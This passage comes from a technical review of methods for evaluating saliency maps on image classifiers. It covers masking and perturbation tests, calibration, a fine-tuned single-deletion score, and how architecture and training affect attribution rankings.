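LRP's map files are 60% larger on ResNet-50, while the other two methods' files hardly change in size. Masking doesn't affect these sizes, so the LRP maps themselves differ between the networks. This is consistent with the idea that LRP's rules suit ResNet-50 less well.

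Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the score then levelled off. Removing 10% of the pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog eliminated most of the score, although the dog still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that mislead the network. They count this against Integrated Gradients because it found the pixels the network is most sensitive to but not the whole pattern that identifies the dog.

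### Tiny perturbations instead of masks

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, use adversarial examples as the test itself. To avoid the unfamiliar images that black pixels create, they change every pixel value by the smallest possible step:

$$x^* = x + \tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which rises as the true class's probability falls. The altered image looks the same to a person but usually changes the network's answer, and the test excludes images where the answer stays the same. The test then restores the original pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and measures the area under the curve of the true class's probability. A larger area is better.

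Unlike Meta-Rank, this study tested every combination of its five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and RepVGG-B0) and three datasets (ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays). Nieradzik and colleagues ranked 16 maps on each of the 15 combinations. Two were controls, an edge detector and random noise.

They measure agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

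| Measure | Mean $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order | Noise came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion, black | 0.236 | 62% | 2 of 15 |
| insertion, black | 0.353 | 68% | 11 of 15 |
| insertion, blurred | 0.432 | 72% | 12 of 15 |
| perturbation | 0.466 | 73% | 15 of 15 |

The improvement over black deletion is substantial. The improvement over blurred insertion is about 2 of the 120 possible pairs among 16 maps, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

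The controls also inflate the agreement. The perturbation measure put noise last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, so the 29 pairs that include a control always agree. If the published average covers all 16 maps, the 14 real methods have an average of

$$\frac{0.466 \times 120 - 29}{91} \approx 0.30$$

Rejecting noise every time is a strength, but an average of 0.30 is little help to a user choosing between real methods. Under blurred insertion, each control took its expected place in 12 of the 15 combinations, so the controls alone could account for the whole difference between the two measures. Recomputing both averages without the controls would show whether they do.

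There is a more serious problem with the measure. Write $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. Because each step is so small, the loss rises by approximately

$$L(x^*) - L(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{255}\sum_i |g_i|$$

Restoring pixel $i$ removes its share, $|g_i|/255$, so the best order starts with the pixels that have the largest absolute derivatives. A plain gradient map of the true-class probability gives this ranking. In this approximation, the gradient map therefore wins on any network, regardless of which regions the network needed.

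The results closely match this. Averaged over the networks, SmoothGrad came first and the gradient second on all three datasets. Under blurred insertion, the next most consistent measure, the gradient had the lowest average score of all 14 real methods. The two measures can't both be right about the gradient, and their consistency is no reason to prefer either.

Nieradzik and colleagues also point out that their curves are smoother. The probability rises or stays level at 97% of steps, compared with 65% for blurred insertion. This smoothness shows that the perturbation is mild, but it doesn't show that the ranking is faithful. Under the same approximation, restoring any pixel lowers the loss, so the probability should rise steadily whatever the order, even a random one.

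*EvalAttAI* (2023) describes another perturbation-based test, in which only the gradient and SmoothGrad beat a random baseline on every network. In Meta-Rank, the gradient ranked fourth of eight. Methods that win across many networks in one kind of test may therefore not win in another, even on similar networks.

### Why rankings change between networks

A saliency method may win on one network and not another because its rules fit some architectures badly. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* that no fixed rule for passing gradients back through a network suits every network and image. Their method uses an optimiser to choose the rule for each image, based on how masking with the resulting map changes the class score. On ImageNet, it won the most-important-first test by a wide margin on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3.

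That is consistent with fixed rules being the problem. However, the method optimises nearly the same quantity that the masking test measures, so it might win on every network even if the fixed rules suited all three equally well.

Evidence that doesn't involve masking is more useful here. *CASE* (2025) tested whether saliency maps for different classes really differ. Every method passed on DenseNet, but some, including Grad-CAM, failed on VGG and ResNet. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, and found that rankings from the convolutional network didn't reliably carry over to the transformers. They link some failures to particular network designs. For example, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, did poorly on transformers in which every image patch exchanges information with every other. Only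 one of their networks is purely convolutional, so their results can't show how far rankings carry over between convolutional networks.

Near ties between methods are probably a common cause of low correlation between rankings on different networks. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that methods with quite different mechanisms can perform alike when compared fairly, although it measured how well maps locate objects rather than the effect of masking. Nishankar and colleagues also report that one of their faithfulness measures barely separated the methods. If four of eight methods are nearly tied, their order on each network is close to random, and the correlation will be low even if each method is as faithful on one network as on the other.

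The same fill can also affect networks differently, since black squares may confuse one network much more than another. This weakens Nishankar and colleagues' claim that fixing the settings of every measure ensures that the remaining differences come from the architectures.

An experiment on text classifiers shows how large this problem can be. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked saliency methods for language models using seven ways of replacing words. For a model fine-tuned on the task, all seven gave similar rankings. For an off-the-shelf model, the rankings were similar when a program wrote fluent replacements, but not when cruder methods such as deleting words were used. The paper suggests that the cruder methods may have produced text unfamiliar to the model. Two image networks could differ in the same way.

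### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Same network, new images | Same networks, new fill |
|---|---|---|
| near ties | the tied methods change places again | the gaps between them usually stay small |
| effect of the fill | the order stays the same | the networks agree more, or disagree about other methods |
| rules that fit badly | the order stays the same | the same method still does badly on the same network |

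The check for near ties takes the least work and should come first. A researcher splits the images into two random halves, ranks the methods on each half using the same network, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. If this correlation is 0.95 on each network but the correlation between the networks is 0.50, noise from the choice of images can't explain the disagreement. If the halves correlate at only 0.55, that noise explains most of it. Paired confidence intervals for the difference between two methods show which swaps are real. In the example with five methods, the interval for A and B would probably include zero on both networks, while the interval for C and D might exclude zero on both.

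Researchers can check whether the fill affects the results by repeating the comparison on every network with a second fill. If two networks rank the methods differently when the masked regions are black squares but agree when they are blurred, the black squares are the likely cause of the disagreement. Training the networks on masked images can reduce the fill's effect. Hesse and colleagues do this in their in-domain single-deletion score, and they got more stable rankings with it.

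If a method still does badly on one network after these checks, poor fit becomes the best explanation. In that case, occlusion and RISE should also keep their ranks across networks better than LRP does, since they use only the network's outputs and have no rules for particular layers. Samek and colleagues' explanation could be tested directly by training two versions of ResNet-50, one with pooling in place of the convolutions that skip positions, and several copies of each from different random starts. The type of layer matters if LRP improves relative to the other methods in every copy with pooling, but not if its rank varies as much between copies of the same version as between the two versions.

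## What differences between architectures indicate

Suppose masking the top-ranked tenth of each image lowers the true-class probability by 0.5 on VGG-16 but only by 0.3 on ResNet-50, with the same saliency method on both. The maps for VGG-16 may be more faithful, but there are other possible explanations. VGG-16 may be more sensitive to any mask, or its probability may fall further for the same loss of evidence. It may also rely on fewer regions, so that the first few masks remove most of the evidence.

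Even if the saliency maps for two networks are perfect, their results can differ because one network spreads its evidence over more of the image. For example, an image might have ten regions whose contributions to the logit add up to 10. Network P gets all 10 from one region, and network Q gets 2 from each of five regions. The table gives the average fall in the logit over ten masking steps.

| Masking order | P | Q |
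|---|---|---|
| correct map, most important first | 10 | 8 |
| random | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| difference | 4.5 | 2.5 |

P's map beats a random order by a much larger margin than Q's, although neither map could be any better.

Some comparisons change the saliency method along with the network. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks. Its maps came from Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, while the convolutional networks' maps came from Grad-CAM. The paper suggests that the Grad-CAM maps spread importance over many pixels the networks didn't need. It also notes that the transformer's maps had a finer grid and a more direct link to the network's output. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect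 of the architecture from that of the saliency method.

Using the same methods on every architecture helps, but a method may still suit one architecture better than another. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and related methods located objects best on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention.

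### Calibration

Suppose a network has two classes, and the true class's logit is 4 higher than the other's. Masking a region lowers this margin to 2. The probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, so it falls by 0.101, from 0.982 to 0.881.

Halving every logit in the network doesn't change its decision on any image or the order in which a gradient map of the logit ranks the regions. But the margin now falls from 2 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.881 to 0.731. This drop of 0.150 is almost 50% larger than before.

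Larger losses of evidence reverse the effect:

| Margin of 4 falls to | Fall in probability | Fall with all logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| −2 | 0.863 | 0.612 |

The less confident network looks more sensitive early in the masking curve and less sensitive later, so no constant factor can correct the comparison. Dividing by the starting probability makes the first row worse, with relative falls of 0.103 and 0.170. Tracking the margin doesn't help either, because it falls by 2 in one network and by 1 in the other.

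Researchers could rescale each network's logits until its probabilities match its accuracy on intact images. This would remove the simplest differences between the networks, but a network that is well calibrated on intact images may still be badly overconfident on masked ones.

### Tolerance of masked images

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, cite an earlier experiment that removed a random half of the regions in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a small transformer, still reached 70%. The experiment used no saliency map, so map quality can't explain any of the difference. In a masking test that fills removed regions the same way, ResNet-50's score would probably fall faster than DeiT-S's with almost any map.

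Training can also affect how well a network tolerates masking. Picard and colleagues attribute the less stable insertion results on their vision transformer to its architecture and to data augmentation, which means making random changes to training images. The transformer differed in both from the ResNet-50 they compared it with, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Training on images with randomly erased rectangles, for example, will prepare a network for black squares whatever its architecture.

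### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed a score for comparing networks without these problems. It uses the following steps:

1. Divide each image into 16 square patches, in a 4×4 grid.
2. Take a trained network and train it for another 30 epochs. In half of the training images, replace one random patch with zeros, which after the usual rescaling means the mean colour.
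3. Run a validation image through the network and record its true-class logit.
4. Cover one patch, record how far the logit falls, and restore the patch. Do the same for the other 15 patches.
5. Compute a saliency map of the intact image and add up its values within each patch.
6. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls.
7. Repeat this for the whole ImageNet validation set and average the correlations.

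With $a_{n,m}$ as the map's sum in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ as the image without that patch, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\Big(\big(a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}\big),\ \big(f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(1)}),\dots,f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(16)})\big)\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the map always ranks the patches in the order of their effects, and a random map scores 0 on average. Halving every logit halves every fall but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scaling in the calibration example does not change this score. Perfect maps for networks P and Q would both score 1, however widely each network's evidence is spread.

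The test compares each intact image with versions that lack one patch. Step 2 fine-tunes the network on equal numbers of both kinds of image, so the masked images are familiar to it. The missing patch in the training images is random, so its position gives no information about the class or any saliency map. This avoids the leakage that affects ROAR, and the same fine-tuned network can test every saliency method.

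Using the logit still has one weakness. If covering a patch lowers the logits of all classes by the same amount, the patch scores as important even though the probabilities don't change.

Hesse and colleagues checked the fine-tuning by covering the patch in each image whose loss did the most damage. The last two columns of the table therefore show roughly what share of images each network classifies correctly no matter which single patch is covered. All figures are percentages.

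| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch, before | Worst patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 72.07 | 36.39 | 46.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 70.55 | 30.84 | 43.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12 | 76.92 | 41.94 | 53.97 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.81 | 75.14 | 42.50 | 49.34 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32 | 78.78 | 46.91 | 57.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.43 | 82.74 | 57.92 | 64.55 |
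| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88 | 75.81 | 34.13 | 38.26 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21 | 68.37 | 47.36 | 55.21 |

With the worst patch masked, ResNet-50 lost about 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and about 23 afterwards. Roughly a third of the original loss may therefore have come from the unfamiliar fill, although the network could also have learned to use other evidence during the extra training. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 lost 24 points before fine-tuning and 18 afterwards, so its advantage over ResNet-50 narrowed from about 10 points to about 5.

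Fine-tuning also changed which saliency method did best on ResNet-50:

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| gradient | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Across all the methods, the rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so most of the order stayed the same. But Grad-CAM's score fell by nearly a third, and it no longer ranked first.

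Under the linear argument about fills, a method should do best when its reference matches the fill. This did not hold here for the two versions of Integrated Gradients. The fill was zero, but the random reference did better than the zero reference on both networks.

### What the score shows about architectures

Hesse and colleagues say that a change of architecture improves attribution if most saliency methods score higher after it. By this standard, VGG-16 ranked first, ResNet-50 second and ViT-B/16 last. VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 differ in almost every part of their design, so comparing them can't show which part matters.

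Comparisons within one family are more informative. Scores fell steadily from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, and deeper versions of VGG also scored lower. A ResNet-50 with wider layers scored lower than the standard one for almost every method. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 raised the score of every method tested, and removing the bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its outputs) as well raised almost all of them further. The same two changes raised scores on VGG-16 for almost all methods.

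Even these careful comparisons change more than one thing, because removing batch normalisation requires a different way of starting the training. The study also doesn't show how much the scores vary between copies of one architecture trained from different random starts. Five fine-tuning runs of ResNet-50 gave rankings with correlations of at least 0.996, but fine-tuning starts from an already trained network, so the resulting networks shared most of what they had learned.

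Depth may lower the score because it makes regions interact more, which a map with one number per patch can't show. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured these interactions. They replaced every second patch in every second row of an image with its mean colour, which covers about a quarter of the image. They did this for all the chosen patches together and for each one alone, and then compared

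$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i\big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the class logit and $\delta_i$ is the change that masks patch $i$. If the patches don't interact, the two sides are equal. On VGG-16 they were closely correlated for patches wider than about 30 pixels, and the agreement was weaker on deeper and more accurate networks. This fits the higher scores on VGG-16 and the lower ones on deep ResNets, though neither study tests the connection directly.

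BagNet-33, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in the same paper, has no interactions between image patches, and its map of patch scores is part of the network. Hesse and colleagues gave this built-in map a score of 0.797, while the best method for ordinary networks reached 0.255 on ResNet-50. The built-in map of a B-cos ResNet-50, a network designed so that its output is a weighted sum of its input pixels, scored 0.314.

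BagNet-33 scores high, at 0.797, but its design nearly guarantees a high score. The score probably falls short of 1 because some of the network's 33×33 patches cross the border of the covered 56×56 square, and because the filled area has its own score. The 0.797 measures BagNet-33 together with its built-in map, so it doesn't imply that Grad-CAM or RISE would explain BagNet-33 equally well.

### Accuracy and attribution

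Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy against the score of its best saliency method, and the more accurate networks tended to score lower. BagNet-33 reached 68.37% accuracy after fine-tuning, more than eight points below ResNet-50. The size of the trade-off varied. The B-cos network scored better than any method did on ResNet-50, with only about one point less accuracy. Adding depth reduced attribution quality more per point of accuracy gained than adding width did.

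The best method also varied with the network's score. A variant of Grad-CAM tended to do best on networks with high scores, and Integrated Gradients with a random reference on those with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a method may need only the last layer to explain a simple network, but has to consider all the layers of a complicated one.

Samek and colleagues had found the opposite relationship within one architecture, where AOPC correlated with accuracy as the network trained. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 was brief, and they left a proper investigation to later work.

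The two results can both be right. A network early in training has learned little that a map could show, so its maps can improve along with its accuracy. Two fully trained networks have both learned to recognise the objects, and the more accurate one may do so by combining regions in ways a map can't show.

A network's growing confidence can raise AOPC but not the single-deletion score. Computing the single-deletion score at every stage of a CIFAR-10 run would show whether the saliency maps improve or the network only becomes more confident.

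### Limits of the single-deletion score

Each patch in this test covers a sixteenth of the image, so the score doesn't measure detail within a patch. Hesse and colleagues also tried 4 and 64 patches. Method rankings correlated at 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches and at 0.90 between 16 and 64. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did slightly better with fewer patches.

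The test also misses evidence that appears in more than one place, because it restores each patch before covering the next. In the earlier photograph of two goldfish, it would penalise a map that marks the fish.

The extra training takes about seven hours for a ResNet-50 and produces a slightly different network from the one being explained. Hesse and colleagues found that the target class's probability changed by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the two original networks. Their Grad-CAM maps showed a similar pattern. These results make the fine-tuned network a reasonable stand-in for the original, but they don't prove that it uses the same evidence in every image.

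### Why the rankings are steadier than Meta-Rank's

Hesse and colleagues describe their ranking of methods as fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but Duan and colleagues rarely found strong agreement between networks in their Meta-Rank benchmark. Part of the difference between these results may be real, because fine-tuning makes the networks respond more similarly to the fill that replaces masked regions. When Hesse and colleagues changed the fill for both training and testing, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 for random values and 0.96 for blur.

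Single deletion also keeps the test close to the image that the map explains. Meta-Rank removes pixels cumulatively, so much of its score depends on images that the map was not made to explain. Hesse and colleagues also ran a cumulative test. With maps computed once, absolute values did better than signed ones. When they recomputed the maps after each step, signed Input×Gradient and signed Integrated Gradients improved enough to become the best methods. The ranking on a single network can therefore change depending on how far the masked images are from the original.

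Some of the agreement between networks probably comes from the choice of methods. Hesse and colleagues tested 23, including signed, absolute and smoothed versions of the same map, and some of these versions scored very differently. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a random reference scored 0.255 with signed values and 0.125 with absolute ones, and smoothed Input×Gradient scored −0.005. Such gaps are likely to persist across networks and raise the agreement, whereas Meta-Rank's eight methods included some with similar scores.

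The two studies also use different standards for stability. One describes its plot as "fairly stable", while Duan and colleagues required a correlation above 0.8. Even in the study with more stable results, the best-scoring method changed between networks. Running both tests on the same eight methods and the same networks would show how much of the difference between the studies comes from the procedure.

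### Dividing by each network's random order

The simplest way to control for a network's tolerance of masking is to also mask regions in random order, then compare the accuracy curve for each saliency map with the random curve. *EvalAttAI* does this for three networks with the ResNet-18 design: one trained normally, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and a Bayesian one that represents its weights as probability distributions. The last two are robust networks, so they should keep more of their accuracy on altered images. The paper divides each accuracy curve by the same network's random curve, so random masking always equals 1.

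This removes the differences in the networks' starting accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 84% for the ordinary network, 70% for the noise-trained one and 68% for the Bayesian one. It doesn't make deletion and insertion agree. The last column of this table gives Spearman's correlation between the paper's two rankings of six saliency methods.

| Network | Accuracy | Deletion against insertion |
|---|---|---|
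| ordinary | 84% | −0.83 |
| trained on noise | 70% | −0.89 |
| Bayesian | 68% | −0.71 |

On the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients ranked first in deletion and last in insertion, while Grad-CAM ranked last in deletion and first in insertion. The Grad-CAM maps came from the first convolutional layer instead of a late one, so this result is weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs as people normally use it. But the other methods' rankings also tended to change between the two tests, and a network that looks easier to explain in one test may look harder in the other.

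The paper blames the fill and proposes its own test, which covers nothing. It adds a faint copy of the saliency map to the image, again and again:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + 0.1\,a$$

where $a$ is the map. A faithful map should make accuracy fall quickly. Across CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, no network was consistently easier to explain than the others. The Bayesian network did best when the map was a plain gradient, but the paper found no general benefit from robustness.

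The random baseline is a problem in this test because it consists of Gaussian noise. A network trained on noisy images is robust to such noise, so its baseline should stay high, and dividing by a high baseline makes the effect of every map look larger. A neutral comparison would need a baseline that none of the networks were trained on.

Even with a neutral baseline, dividing by the random curve can't correct for concentrated evidence, as networks P and Q show.

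### Maps that are known to be correct

If researchers know the correct map in advance, they can test the network's tolerance without also testing a saliency method. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) built two image sets for this purpose. In Hard MNIST, a large handwritten digit appears somewhere on a coloured background, among smaller digits and patches of noise, and only the large digit determines the label. In the other set, every chest X-ray labelled "normal" contains a faint patch of noise.

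The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities when the pixels outside the correct region are replaced with the dataset's mean colour. A network that used only the correct region and was unaffected by the fill colour would score 0. All three networks in the table use the ResNet-18 architecture.

| Training | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.107 | 0.0032 |
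| with random masks | 0.167 | 0.0536 |
| DiET | 0.027 | 0.0009 |

DiET, Bhalla and colleagues' own method, alternates between shrinking the visible part of each image as far as the network's output allows and training the network to give the original output for the masked images. Its low scores are therefore expected. The more important result for masking tests is that the same correct map produced a change six times larger in one network than in another with the same architecture.

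Training on random masks made the network less tolerant here, which suggests that training with scattered holes doesn't prepare a network for the loss of a whole background. Such training may therefore fail to make two networks comparable.

The X-rays are the better control because Bhalla and colleagues checked what the network used. When they moved the noise patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. On Hard MNIST, the correct map follows from how they made the images, but the network may still have picked up something from the background.

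Knowing the correct region also helps identify faulty maps. The original network relied on the noise patch and hardly reacted to masking the rest of an X-ray, so a poor score on these images would point to a problem with the map. Bhalla and colleagues scored each map by dividing the overlap between its top-ranked pixels and the patch by their combined area. Grad-CAM failed to find the patch, scoring 0.000, and SmoothGrad scored 0.045. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, scored 0.528.

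For real photographs, researchers can only approximate this control. Bhalla and colleagues masked 60% of the pixels in portraits that a DiET network classified by hair colour. Accuracy was 96.7% after masking the lowest-ranked pixels, 82.6% after masking random ones and 39.2% after masking the highest-ranked ones. Since the network remained accurate with most of the picture covered by the lowest-ranked mask, the fill alone is unlikely to explain the low accuracy after masking the highest-ranked pixels.

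### Applying one network's masks to another

A tester can also apply the same masks to several networks, so that the quality of the map can't account for differences between them. Brendel and Bethge used BagNet maps to choose 8×8-pixel patches and masked them in VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The probability of the leading class fell most in VGG-16 and less in the deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge infer that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account. Their interaction test supports this, but differences in calibration and in tolerance of the fill could produce the same pattern in probabilities.

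The BagNet masks also lowered the scores more than masks from several methods with full access to the tested network, including Integrated Gradients. Much of the evidence in these photographs is therefore useful to all the networks, and a map can outperform other maps in a masking test without containing any information about the network under test.

In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained a network to make masks that would confuse any classifier. During training, the masks had to confuse a changing collection of saved classifiers, each trained further on masked images. A second version only had to confuse one fixed ResNet-50. Both versions' masks marked about half of each image on average.

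Żołna and colleagues tested the masks on 20 ResNet-50s trained from different random initializations and 17 pretrained ResNet, VGG and DenseNet networks. Most of these networks misclassified images covered with the fixed classifier's masks, but accuracy rose sharply when a simple inpainting program filled the holes. These masks had therefore left much of the evidence in place, and the pattern of the holes probably caused the errors. Inpainting did not produce a similar rise with the classifier-agnostic masks, because too little evidence remained around the holes.

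The fixed classifier's masks fooled dozens of other networks, so artefacts can transfer between networks as easily as real evidence. Anyone who tests masks on a second network should therefore repeat the test with a different fill for the masked regions.

A failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret, because a mask can fail on a second network and still be faithful to the first. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. Two equally accurate classifiers could then use different copies, one only the left and the other only the right. Masking the region that a correct map highlights for the first classifier would have no effect on the second.

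Jiang and colleagues use these failures to compare the networks themselves. In cross-testing, they compute a map on one network, reveal the top-ranked pixels of a blurred image to a second network, and measure the insertion area. They then rescale each network's result:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where $t$ is the network's average confidence on intact images and $b$ its average confidence on fully blurred ones. Convolutional networks formed one cluster, transformers another, and ConvNeXt a third. Networks in the same cluster responded better to each other's maps, which suggests that they use similar parts of an image.

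The rescaling gives all networks the same start and end points, but calibration still affects the scores in between. In the two-class example, if a fully blurred image has a margin of 0, the partly masked image has a rescaled score of 0.79 with the original logits and 0.61 with the halved ones. Differences in calibration could therefore explain some of the distance between networks, though it would be surprising if they alone produced clusters that match the families so well.

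### How networks combine their evidence

Jiang and colleagues also measured directly how widely the evidence each network uses is spread across an image. They divided the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images into 7×7 grids and searched for the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original probability when the rest of the image is blurred. Most images have several such sets. They then removed patches one after another from each set and counted the reduced sets that still kept at least half of the original probability.

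| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Reduced sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

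The convolutional networks other than ConvNeXt have few reduced sets. Their confidence drops quickly once part of a sufficient set is missing, but another sufficient set can often support the same prediction. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour disjunctive. ConvNeXt and the ordinary transformers are more compositional: they add up evidence from many patches and lose confidence gradually. Even with perfect saliency maps, the two kinds of network would produce masking curves of different shapes.

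The averages in the last column call for some caution. Ten sets of about six patches have only around 700 subsets, far fewer than the average of 5,360 for ConvNeXt. Either a minority of images with very large sets pulls up the average, or the count includes the same subset more than once.

In further experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that the type of normalisation mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention. Batch normalisation made networks less compositional, while layer normalisation and group normalisation, which don't use stored averages from the training images, made them more compositional. This may help explain why Hesse and colleagues got better scores after removing batch normalisation. If another set of patches can support the prediction when one patch is removed, the fall in the logit is a poor measure of what that patch contributed. But the explanation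 is incomplete, because vision transformers use layer normalisation and ViT-B/16 still had the lowest scores of the three architectures.

Training changed these numbers as much as architecture did. Sufficient sets are 1.3 patches smaller in the ResNet-50 trained with newer data augmentation than in the older ResNet-50, while the older ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ by only 0.4 patches. Training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network cut its reduced sets by about four-fifths. A gap between two downloaded networks may therefore come from their training, even when the obvious difference is in their layers.
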